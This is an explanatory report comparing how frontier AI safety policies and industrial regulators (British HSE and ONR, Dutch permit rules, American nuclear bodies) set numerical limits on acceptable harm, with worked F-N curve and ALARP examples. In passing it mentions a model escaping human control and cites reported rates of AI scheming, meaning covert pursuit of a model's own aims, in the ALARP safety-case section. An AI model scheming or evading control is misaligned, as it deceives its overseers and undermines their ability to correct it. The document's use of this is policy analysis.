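# Numerical limits on acceptable harm in frontier AI safety policies, compared with industrial risk limits

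## What a limit on acceptable harm is

A limit on acceptable harm is a rule, fixed in advance, about how much danger an activity may create for other people before someone must stop it or make it safer. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and flood defences have used such limits for decades, and many express them as numbers, such as one death per million people per year. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have published rules with a similar purpose. In these frontier AI safety policies, firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind explain how they look for severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, and what they will do if a model is too dangerous to train or release.

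Regulators and AI companies both have to decide how much risk to other people is too much. A limit of zero is not usable. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review for the RAND research institute, Solomon and Nelson (1982) observed that nobody could even estimate the price of zero risk. A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it names a figure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a release that raises the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%.

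### Three things that go by the name of threshold

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane's continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours (10⁻⁹ per flight-hour). This limit specifies a severity and a frequency, and an engineer who can estimate the frequency can tell whether a design meets it.

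A capability threshold describes something an AI model can do. For example, a company might decide that once a model can talk a novice through acquiring a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. This rule doesn't specify a probability of harm. OpenAI's 2023 policy had "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do.

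Companies have a practical reason to base thresholds on capabilities, because they can test a model for a skill but have very few records of past AI accidents from which to estimate a frequency. However, a skill is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the skill, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society defends itself. In 2024, it seemed to Koessler and colleagues that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom considered how likely the disaster was.

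A harm definition specifies how much damage makes an event severe or catastrophic, but not how often such an event may happen. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined a "serious" reactor accident as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized jet airliner crash. That description alone is a harm definition. The committee turned it into a risk threshold by adding a frequency of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) per reactor per year.

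How a limit defines the harm matters as much as the number. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, government staff had suggested the same 10⁻⁶ three years before the committee did. The staff counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to a whole-body radiation dose of more than 25 rem. An accident can exceed that dose and kill far fewer people than a planeload, so the committee's version was more lenient at the same frequency.

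### Whose risk, and compared with what

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a person in a given place or job. Societal risk is the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people. Suppose one chlorine tank stands next to a farmhouse and an identical tank stands equally close to a housing estate. A person living beside either tank runs the same individual risk, but the societal risk is far higher at the estate, because one leak there could kill hundreds. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the two sites alike, so many regulators set a limit of each kind.

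Either limit also needs a scope. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. American launch regulators once applied separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ covering all three. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but it allows almost the same total risk, because the three old limits add up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴.

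For AI, the harder problem of scope is choosing the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of terrorist attack would be 1.0% in a world without capable AI models, and that a new model on its own would raise it to 1.5%. The model's absolute risk, meaning all the risk it creates regardless of what others are doing, is 0.5 percentage points. If rival models have already raised the chance to 1.4% and the new model raises it to 1.5%, its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. If refusals and monitoring stop four-fifths of the misuse, the absolute risk of 0.5 percentage points falls to a residual risk of 0.1.

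Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually favor a limit on marginal risk, the amount of risk the AI adds. They say this increase should be measured as an absolute difference, not as a percentage of the baseline, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that if each company includes its rivals' current or even expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly on the ground that the others will. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would double the 1.0% in the example, even though each would pass a marginal limit of 0.2 points.

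### Drawing an F-N curve

Individual risk can be described with one number, but societal risk takes several, because a single site can have fairly common small accidents and very rare large ones. Engineers plot them all on an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

An imaginary plant has three possible accidents. A burst pipe would kill one worker and has a frequency of 10⁻³ a year, or once in a thousand years. A fire would kill 10 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. A toxic cloud would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year.

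| Accident | Deaths, N | Frequency of this accident (per year) | F, frequency of N or more deaths (per year) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 1 | 10⁻³ | 1.011 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Fire | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Toxic cloud | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| All three | | | | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

Each value of F is the sum of the frequencies in its own row and the rows below it. Only the cloud kills 100 or more people, so F at 100 is 10⁻⁶. The fire and the cloud both kill 10 or more, so F at 10 is 10⁻⁵ plus 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F at 1 is the sum of all three frequencies, 1.011 × 10⁻³. On the graph, these values form a descending staircase that drops just after N = 1, stays flat until 10, drops again, stays flat until 100, and ends there. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step representing a factor of ten,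 because on ordinary axes the cloud's frequency would look like zero.

Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives the expected deaths per year, 1.2 × 10⁻³, or about one death every 830 years. Adding up F for every whole number N from 1 to 100 (one value of 1.011 × 10⁻³, nine of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and ninety of 10⁻⁶) gives the same total, so the average can be calculated from the curve. The curve also shows how frequency varies with the number of deaths, which the average does not. A plant whose only possible accident killed 1,200 people once in a million years would have the same expected deaths but a different curve.

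### What the slope of a limit line means

A regulator turns the graph into a rule by drawing a straight line across it and requiring the staircase to stay below the line. On logarithmic axes, a straight line has the formula F = C/Nᵃ, where C is the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths and the slope is −a. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and with a slope of −2 it must be a hundred times as rare. The steeper line expresses an aversion to large accidents, because it treats a hundred deaths in one accident as worse than a hundred deaths in separate accidents.

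The choice of slope can decide whether a plant may operate. If C is 2 × 10⁻³, a line of slope −1 allows frequencies of 2 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 1, 10 and 100 deaths, and the imaginary plant meets the limit everywhere. A line of slope −2 with the same C allows 2 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. The plant now fails at 100 deaths, where its frequency is five times the limit because of a toxic cloud that accounts for one-twelfth of its expected deaths.

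Proposed and adopted limits differ in how much extra weight they give to large accidents. Around 1981, the reactor builder General Atomics proposed a line of slope −1 for property damage, as the "equi-risk" choice suited to commerce. The Dutch limit line for hazardous sites has a slope of −2. In 1980, the American advisory committee proposed a milder aversion to large accidents than the Dutch line, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If that coefficient is used as an exponent on the death toll, 100 deaths in one accident count as about 250.

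One argument for aversion of this kind is that a large accident also empties towns, ruins farmland and may end an industry, and a graph of deaths shows none of this. Solomon and Nelson replied that analysts should count those indirect harms directly, and that anyone who does so and then adds an aversion factor counts them twice. Their argument is sound, but it helps only where someone has counted those harms. An argument against aversion is the complaint, discussed in Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, that officials overreact to rare and dramatic dangers and neglect ordinary ones. At the imaginary plant, an operator who spends the whole safety budget on the cloud does nothing about the burst pipe, which causes ten of every twelve expected deaths.

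### Where the number comes from

This geometry doesn't determine how high to draw the line. One way to choose is to look at the risks people already accept. Much of that reasoning goes back to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. In his 1969 article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr argued that society had balanced the benefits and harms of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics should show what balance people will tolerate. Starr drew three rough patterns from them. People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. The risk people accept also grows with about the third power of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

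In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data. Starr's third-power relationship between risk and benefit came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2.00 an hour that a miner would have earned for the basic work without the danger, the relationship became roughly linear. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Without it, the fit gave a sixth power. The two fitted lines crossed, so there was no constant factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen also showed that the benefit of electricity, which Starr had valued at about $1,000 a person per year, was $100 by another reasonable method.

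They noted that Starr had hedged these results and that other people had turned them into laws. Their deeper objection applies to any limit based on accepted risks. Statistics record the danger people faced, which may differ from the danger they thought they faced, and past choices made on poor information are weak evidence of what people would choose now. Psychologists later surveyed people directly. The Pump Handle (2013), a public-health blog, describes this research as largely a response to Starr's early work. It reports the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that experts judge a risk by its deaths and injuries, while most other people also consider many other factors.

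Starr (1981) nevertheless applied the method to reactors in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. He proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of the routine risks that people normally accept, and a much lower design target. The gap between the two allowed for error in the estimates. Because the danger falls mainly on people living near a plant, Starr also wanted them to receive compensation as part of the plant's operating costs.

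Starr's abstract gives the lower target as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but these figures are inconsistent, because 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a critique of how AI companies treat risk, repeats both figures without correcting them, as does the NRC history. A year after Starr, Solomon and Nelson took the target to be 10⁻⁸, so the figure in brackets is more likely to be the mistake. They disliked the 10,000-fold gap between the target and the upper bound, which they thought might mask any benefit of having a number at all. The advisory committee's own two figures for early deaths, 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, differed by only a factor of five.

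A regulator can instead weigh cost against benefit. British law does this by requiring operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This method requires putting a price on a life. In 1980 the American advisory committee tentatively suggested $5 million for each early death averted. At that price, it would be worth spending $20,000 on a device that removed the toxic cloud from the imaginary plant, because the device would avert 0.004 expected deaths over 40 years. Applying the committee's aversion coefficient raises the figure to about $50,000.

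Few regulators have worked out a limit systematically in this way. Koessler and colleagues name shipping as the notable exception. Its regulators used a ratio of benefit to deaths, borrowed from aviation, with company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that this proxy would suit AI badly, because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

Most regulators appear to have simply copied the limits of other industries or countries. This is justification by best practice, and it explains why 10⁻⁶ a year is such a common limit on individual risk. An article on Econlib, an economics website, traces the "one in a million" standard to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero. The Environmental Protection Agency applied it to a lifetime of exposure. Someone who runs a risk of one in a million every year for 70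 years has a lifetime risk 70 times as high, so the standard is much stricter when it applies to a lifetime than when it applies to a year. Regulators have no common figure to copy for societal risk. The yearly frequency they accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 100,000.

Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed nuclear criteria and concluded that criteria differing by orders of magnitude could have equally plausible justifications, and that identical numbers could rest on quite different ones. The limits on individual risk alone ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ a year. One group of analysts based a limit of 10⁻⁶ on 1% of the death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest rate for any group. Another proposal based its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the natural variation in background radiation across the United States.

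If calculation cannot determine the limit, somebody has to choose it, and the remaining way to justify the number is by who chose it and how. Accordingly, *Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) treats setting the goal as mainly a social and political task, and estimating whether a reactor meets it as a technical one. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published its draft goals for comment in February 1982. This kind of deliberation gives the people who bear the risk a chance to object before the limit takes effect, though it does not make the number correct.

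Khlaaf and Myers West want the same for AI, where they argue that companies have made the decision themselves. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies in those four industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it, whereas AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

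### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In a parallel statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they also intended to identify such thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the effort to define intolerable AI risk from these two documents.

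The promise concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so it can keep the promise without ever stating a probability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies whose published policies Koessler and colleagues examined that year, had all chosen capabilities. A company that did commit to a number would still struggle to show that it had kept to it, because as of September 2026 Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best available methods for modelling AI risk.

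## Britain: tolerable risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law started with a rule for comparing risks with the burden of averting them, and regulators added numerical limits about forty years later. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the court had to decide which precautions were "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, still builds on that judgment. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer could refuse a precaution only by proving that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

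The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gave employers a general duty to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and inspectors usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in legal proceedings, where the words of the Act apply.

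On its own, the *Edwards* test sets no upper limit on risk. An employer may leave a very large risk in place if every further precaution is expensive enough. HSE thought that society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, so it needed an upper limit as well as a test of cost.

### Canvey Island and Sizewell

The first figures came from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. HSE surveyed how a major accident there could harm the surrounding population. After the survey led to improvements, HSE calculated that the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

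The demand for published limits came from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". This attitude was new, and many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. Some said openly that public discussion would only provoke objections.

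HSE published its answer in 1988, invited comments and printed all of them. The barrister Michael Barnes then examined the document in public as head of the next inquiry, which concerned a reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE took account of the comments and Barnes's examination in the revised edition, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). It left Parliament and the public to make the final judgement about nuclear power's benefits and risks.

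### Three regions and four numbers

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, expect someone to control it properly, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

This gives three regions, from highest risk to lowest: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. No ordinary benefit can justify an unacceptable risk. An operator may run a tolerable risk only after making it as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that the regulator does not usually ask operators to reduce them further. By 1992 HSE had four figures for individual risk.

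| Who bears the risk | Yearly risk of death | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in any industry | 1 in 1,000 | Most that is tolerable |
| Public, from any one large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | Most that is tolerable |
| Public, from a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new designs |
| Anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

HSE based its figure for workers on accident statistics. It found that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers ran a higher risk. This is Chauncey Starr's method of inferring what risks people tolerate from their behaviour, and Otway and Cohen's objection to it applies here too.

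HSE set the limit for the public by dividing the workers' limit by ten. It added that the result, 1 in 10,000, "as it happens" matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. By 1999 the traffic risk had fallen to 1 in 16,800, but HSE kept the limit, so the comparison seems to have been an illustration and not the reason for the figure.

Barnes had wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near Hinkley Point. HSE read this as a condition for one proposal and refused to impose it on all British factories. But it adopted the figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that they could broadly achieve it.

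HSE defended one in a million by comparing it with everyday dangers. It was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't make people change their behaviour. In 2001 HSE added that the average person's risk of dying from all causes is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra one in a million hardly changes it.

Most industries are far below the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them from the activities hardest to control. It also acknowledged that people may tolerate different levels of risk in peace and war.

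HSE is stricter when avoiding a risk costs little. Stopping new homes beside an existing chemical works costs much less than rebuilding the works, so HSE advises against any significant development where a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the limit for people who already live near a plant.

### Fifty deaths in one accident

For societal risk, HSE went back to Canvey Island. In the 1992 document it described how an official committee studying the transport of dangerous substances had turned the Canvey judgement into an F-N line. The committee took 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year as the most that a local community should tolerate, and gave the line a slope of −1, which adds no special aversion to large accidents. (The Dutch line is steeper.)

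In its 2001 document, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This was the same frequency as before, but for a tenth as many deaths. Under the committee's line, such an accident could happen once in 500 years, so the new limit is ten times as strict at that point. HSE again cited the Canvey judgement as the basis, but the passage that sets the figure gives no reason for the change.

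The imaginary plant described earlier meets the criterion. Only its toxic cloud could kill 50 people or more, and the cloud's frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year is 1/200 of the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

Its burst pipe is a bigger problem, because it kills one worker with a frequency of 10⁻³ a year. If the same person always works beside the pipe, that person's risk is already at the 1 in 1,000 limit, even without the fire and the cloud. An operator might share the job among four people and report a risk of 1 in 4,000 for each, although the pipe would burst just as often. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so that rotating staff does not lower the figure.

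HSE applied the 50-death figure only to major industrial installations, and warned that it might not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. For nuclear power, it had tried a limit on the whole industry. In the 1988 edition, HSE concluded that a programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. In the 1992 edition, this meant an accident that eventually killed between 100 and 1,000 people. The nuclear limit was stricter than the Canvey figure or the 1 in 1,000 a year specified for a tide overtopping the Thames Barrier, because Britain could choose whether to have nuclear power.

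In 1992 HSE stopped trying to derive a maximum number of reactors from such a limit, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and utilities would propose stations one at a time. HSE kept a limit for each plant and left the total to broad judgement. A series of AI releases presents the same difficulty.

### The nuclear regulator's targets

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the work of HSE's nuclear inspectorate. It gives inspectors two figures for each target, a basic safety level (BSL) and a much lower basic safety objective (BSO). EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, written for a proposed reactor, equates the objectives with HSE's broadly acceptable level of risk.

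One of ONR's targets limits the radiation dose a person may receive from a fault that the plant's designers must plan for. The permitted dose, in millisieverts (mSv), is higher for rarer faults.

| Yearly frequency of the initial fault | BSL for a person on the site | BSL for a person off the site |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

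The on-site objective is 0.1 mSv, whatever the frequency. For comparison, in 1992 the average dose to workers at British nuclear power stations was usually below 2 mSv a year.

ONR's figures for the public's risk of death are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year, but some AI papers give them in the wrong unit. Koessler and colleagues state both figures "per plant-year", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats this. A rate per plant-year describes how often a plant causes a death, whereas the British figures give the yearly probability that one particular person dies. If 1,000 people live beside a plant and each runs a risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, one death can be expected every ten years. A limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per plant-year would allow one death every 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times stricter for this plant.

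ONR is revising its principles. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, reported that many stakeholders wanted a review of how regulators apply ALARP, and especially of the words "reasonably practicable". The campaign group Stop Sizewell C disagreed, arguing in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that ONR's regulation was already generally proportionate. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the Taskforce called for a review of guidance and a revised tolerability of risk, and the new draft of the principles is part of ONR's response. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR promises to be "less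 risk-averse and more open to innovation".

### A gross-disproportion test

Suppose the imaginary plant will run for another 40 years, and a shut-off valve costing £100,000 would prevent the burst pipe from killing anyone. The expected frequency of a burst is 10⁻³ a year, so over 40 years the valve would avert 0.04 expected deaths.

The next step is to put a monetary value on preventing those deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, the figure British transport officials used for road safety, and at twice that if the death would be from cancer. At £1 million, the valve's benefit is £40,000. The valve costs 2.5 times that, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

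Under *Edwards*, the operator must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so the answer depends on a multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, the operator must spend up to £120,000 and has to fit the valve, but if it is 2, the operator must spend only up to £80,000 and may refuse. HSE holds that the multiplier should rise with the level of risk, which supports a high one here because the worker's risk is already at the limit. But HSE wrote in 1992 that the courts had never fixed the multiplier, and that neither the regulator nor industry had asked them to, since both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

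HSE's 2001 method also discounted future benefits by 6% a year and raised the value of safety by 4% a year as incomes grew. This cuts the valve's benefit to about £28,000, so a multiplier of 3 no longer requires the valve. Completely preventing the toxic cloud has an undiscounted benefit of only £4,000, so even a multiplier of 10 would not require the operator to spend more than £40,000.

HSE does not take the operator's ability to pay into account. Most operators follow recognised good practice instead of doing this calculation, and HSE normally assumes that whoever established the practice balanced cost and risk correctly.

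### Objections to the British approach

The figures have a weak basis. The limit for the public is the workers' limit divided by a round number, and the Canvey limit is the risk that remained at one site after a particular set of improvements. In 1992 HSE defended the Canvey limit on the grounds that Canvey had been through public inquiries and debate in Parliament. That gives the number some political authority but doesn't show that it is right. In 2001 HSE called its criteria guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and said it was explaining its own decisions, not instructing companies. Companies use the criteria as targets anyway. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice, drawing on their experience as safety consultants.

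Actual risks are usually well below the limits, so the limits' weak origins matter less than they might. Which precautions a company must take then depends mostly on the practicability test, and the company that would pay for the precaution carries out that test. This is deliberate, since British law places responsibility for safety on whoever creates the danger. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that offshore operators set their own risk criteria, subject to HSE's scrutiny.

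That scrutiny is strong in the nuclear industry, at least. An operator needs a licence before construction starts, and the inspectorate grants one only when it is satisfied with the design. In 1992 the inspectors assigned to particular sites generally aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time there, and a reactor that had shut down for its periodic inspection could not restart without the inspectorate's consent. A company has little room to distort its figures when inspectors who can close the plant can also check them, but this protection comes from the inspectors rather than from ALARP itself.

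Some people object to putting a price on life. HSE replies that its £1 million figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the value of anyone's life. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 such payments add up to £1 million. HSE also says that the calculation informs its decisions but does not determine them, and that no benefit can justify a risk in the unacceptable region. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the method still leaves neighbours exposed to a danger when the precaution costs too much relative to what other people, on average, would pay to reduce the risk.

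The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the rarest risks. In 1988, HSE estimated that a programme of 20 modern reactors was about ten times less likely than Canvey Island to cause an accident of comparable size. By 1992, after taking more account of human error, it thought that between 20 and 50 reactors would be about as likely as Canvey to kill some hundreds of people. For 20 reactors, the estimated risk had risen roughly tenfold in four years. HSE deals with uncertainty through cautious assumptions, wide engineering margins and backup systems, and its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for numerical cost-benefit analysis when they assessed designs. A numerical limit is more useful when engineers also have these other defences, because they can prevent deaths even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

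### ALARP in AI safety cases

British nuclear operators must justify their plants in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their own policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects, from the standpoint of safety engineering, that AI researchers tend to argue for a model's safety only when a company is about to release it, whereas engineers build the argument from the start of design until the system goes out of use.

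ALARP could help with that by requiring a developer to consider possible safeguards during training as well as before release, and to justify each one it rejected. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported cutting the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of the model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to show that the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

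Risk is harder to assess when the harm has no clear upper bound. Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They propose using ALARP in such cases, because it might allow a company to release the model once the effort needed to reduce the risk further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

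This fails as arithmetic. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it, and the company would have to keep adding safeguards forever.

If the loss is treated as finite, the calculation is possible but very demanding. At HSE's 2001 value, reducing a person's risk of death by one in a million is worth £1. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth £8 billion, before any multiplier and without counting future generations. A developer would therefore need to detect tiny changes in the probability of something that has never happened. In 1992 HSE thought that no one could justifiably claim a failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands for a reactor's safety software, and British designs had to include a simpler, hardwired backup. Ziosi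 and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers need to settle how much residual risk to tolerate, but they also describe the "risk owner" as the one who accepts the risk or spends more to reduce it. In a British nuclear plant, the risk owner works under an external limit and an inspectorate. An AI company applying ALARP under its own policy would itself choose the limit, estimate the risk and judge the cost of reducing it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

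HSE's framework also allows for unbounded harm by letting society reject a hazard before ALARP applies. In 2001 HSE wrote that society may refuse a hazard because its consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". HSE has seldom banned anything outright, but it cites 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, as one case where control was too difficult. Under the British approach, a public authority would first decide whether anyone may run a risk of extinction at all. A developer's costs would be considered only if the authority allowed the risk.

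## The Netherlands: legal limits for people living near hazardous sites

In the Netherlands, a new chemical plant may not expose people in nearby housing to a yearly risk of death above one in a million, and the authorities refuse a permit to any plant that would. British regulators consider a risk of one in a million so low that they usually stop asking for improvements.

The Dutch wanted a firm rule partly because they were short of land. Ben Ale, a risk analyst who worked on Dutch policy from its early years, recalls in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) that housing and industry were always encroaching on each other. After a plan emerged in 1975 to bring tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam, people began to talk of gas clouds exploding with the force of an atomic bomb. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*,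 a history of the period, these fears created the demand for figures.

An early study estimated the risks from six industrial installations near Rotterdam. Everyone involved, including the companies, tried to make the estimates realistic, but the potential for disaster still looked high compared with the risk of floods. Industry did not want this widely known. Ale says that the results for societal risk stayed secret for about five years.

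### One per cent of a child's risk

The limits are part of a policy that the government set out in *Premises for Risk Management*, which it sent to parliament in 1989. In *Not all risk are equal* (1995), the Health Council of the Netherlands credited this document with making risk assessment central to environmental policy.

The argument for 10⁻⁶ starts from the death rate in the safest age group, children of about 10 to 14, of whom roughly one in 10,000 dies each year. If a hazardous site may raise that risk by no more than 1%, the limit is 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan's 2008 thesis on Dutch safety policy, also notes this equivalence, and some American analysts had applied the same reasoning to ten-year-old girls.

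The result depends on the 1%, which does not follow from the death rate. An allowance of 10% would have given 10⁻⁵, the figure the Dutch later adopted for airports, earthquakes and floods.

Other accounts explain the one in a million figure differently. Jongejan traces it to an American cancer study that had proposed a stricter number as its measure of negligible risk. Other writers explain it by the principle that industry should add no more risk than natural hazards such as lightning pose, or say that it was mainly a symbol. In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Dutch social affairs ministry, derived a negligible risk of 10⁻⁷ from flood protection. He multiplied the accepted chance of a coastal flood, 10⁻⁴ a year, by a one in 1,000 chance that a given inhabitant would die in it. The death rate of children therefore seems to have been used to justify a number that was already familiar,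 rather than to derive it.

*Principles of radiation protection* (Health Council, 1994) contrasts Dutch policy with the approach of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which justifies a practice partly by its benefits. The Dutch first tested whether the risk was below the maximum, ignored benefits, and applied the same maximum to every source. At first they also set a lower level for negligible risk. According to *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997), any risk between the two levels had to fall to the negligible level within a generation.

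### What the squared term does

The limit for societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, was first developed for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). In 1978 the research institute TNO began a study of LPG that calculated both the risk to an individual at a given place and the chance of killing a given number of people. TNO declined to say what risk was acceptable, since that was a political matter. Officials developed a limit line of F = 10⁻³/N² a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, and later applied it to every site covered by the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents.

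| Deaths, N | Highest permitted frequency of N or more deaths (per year) | Once in | N times that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years | 10⁻⁵ |
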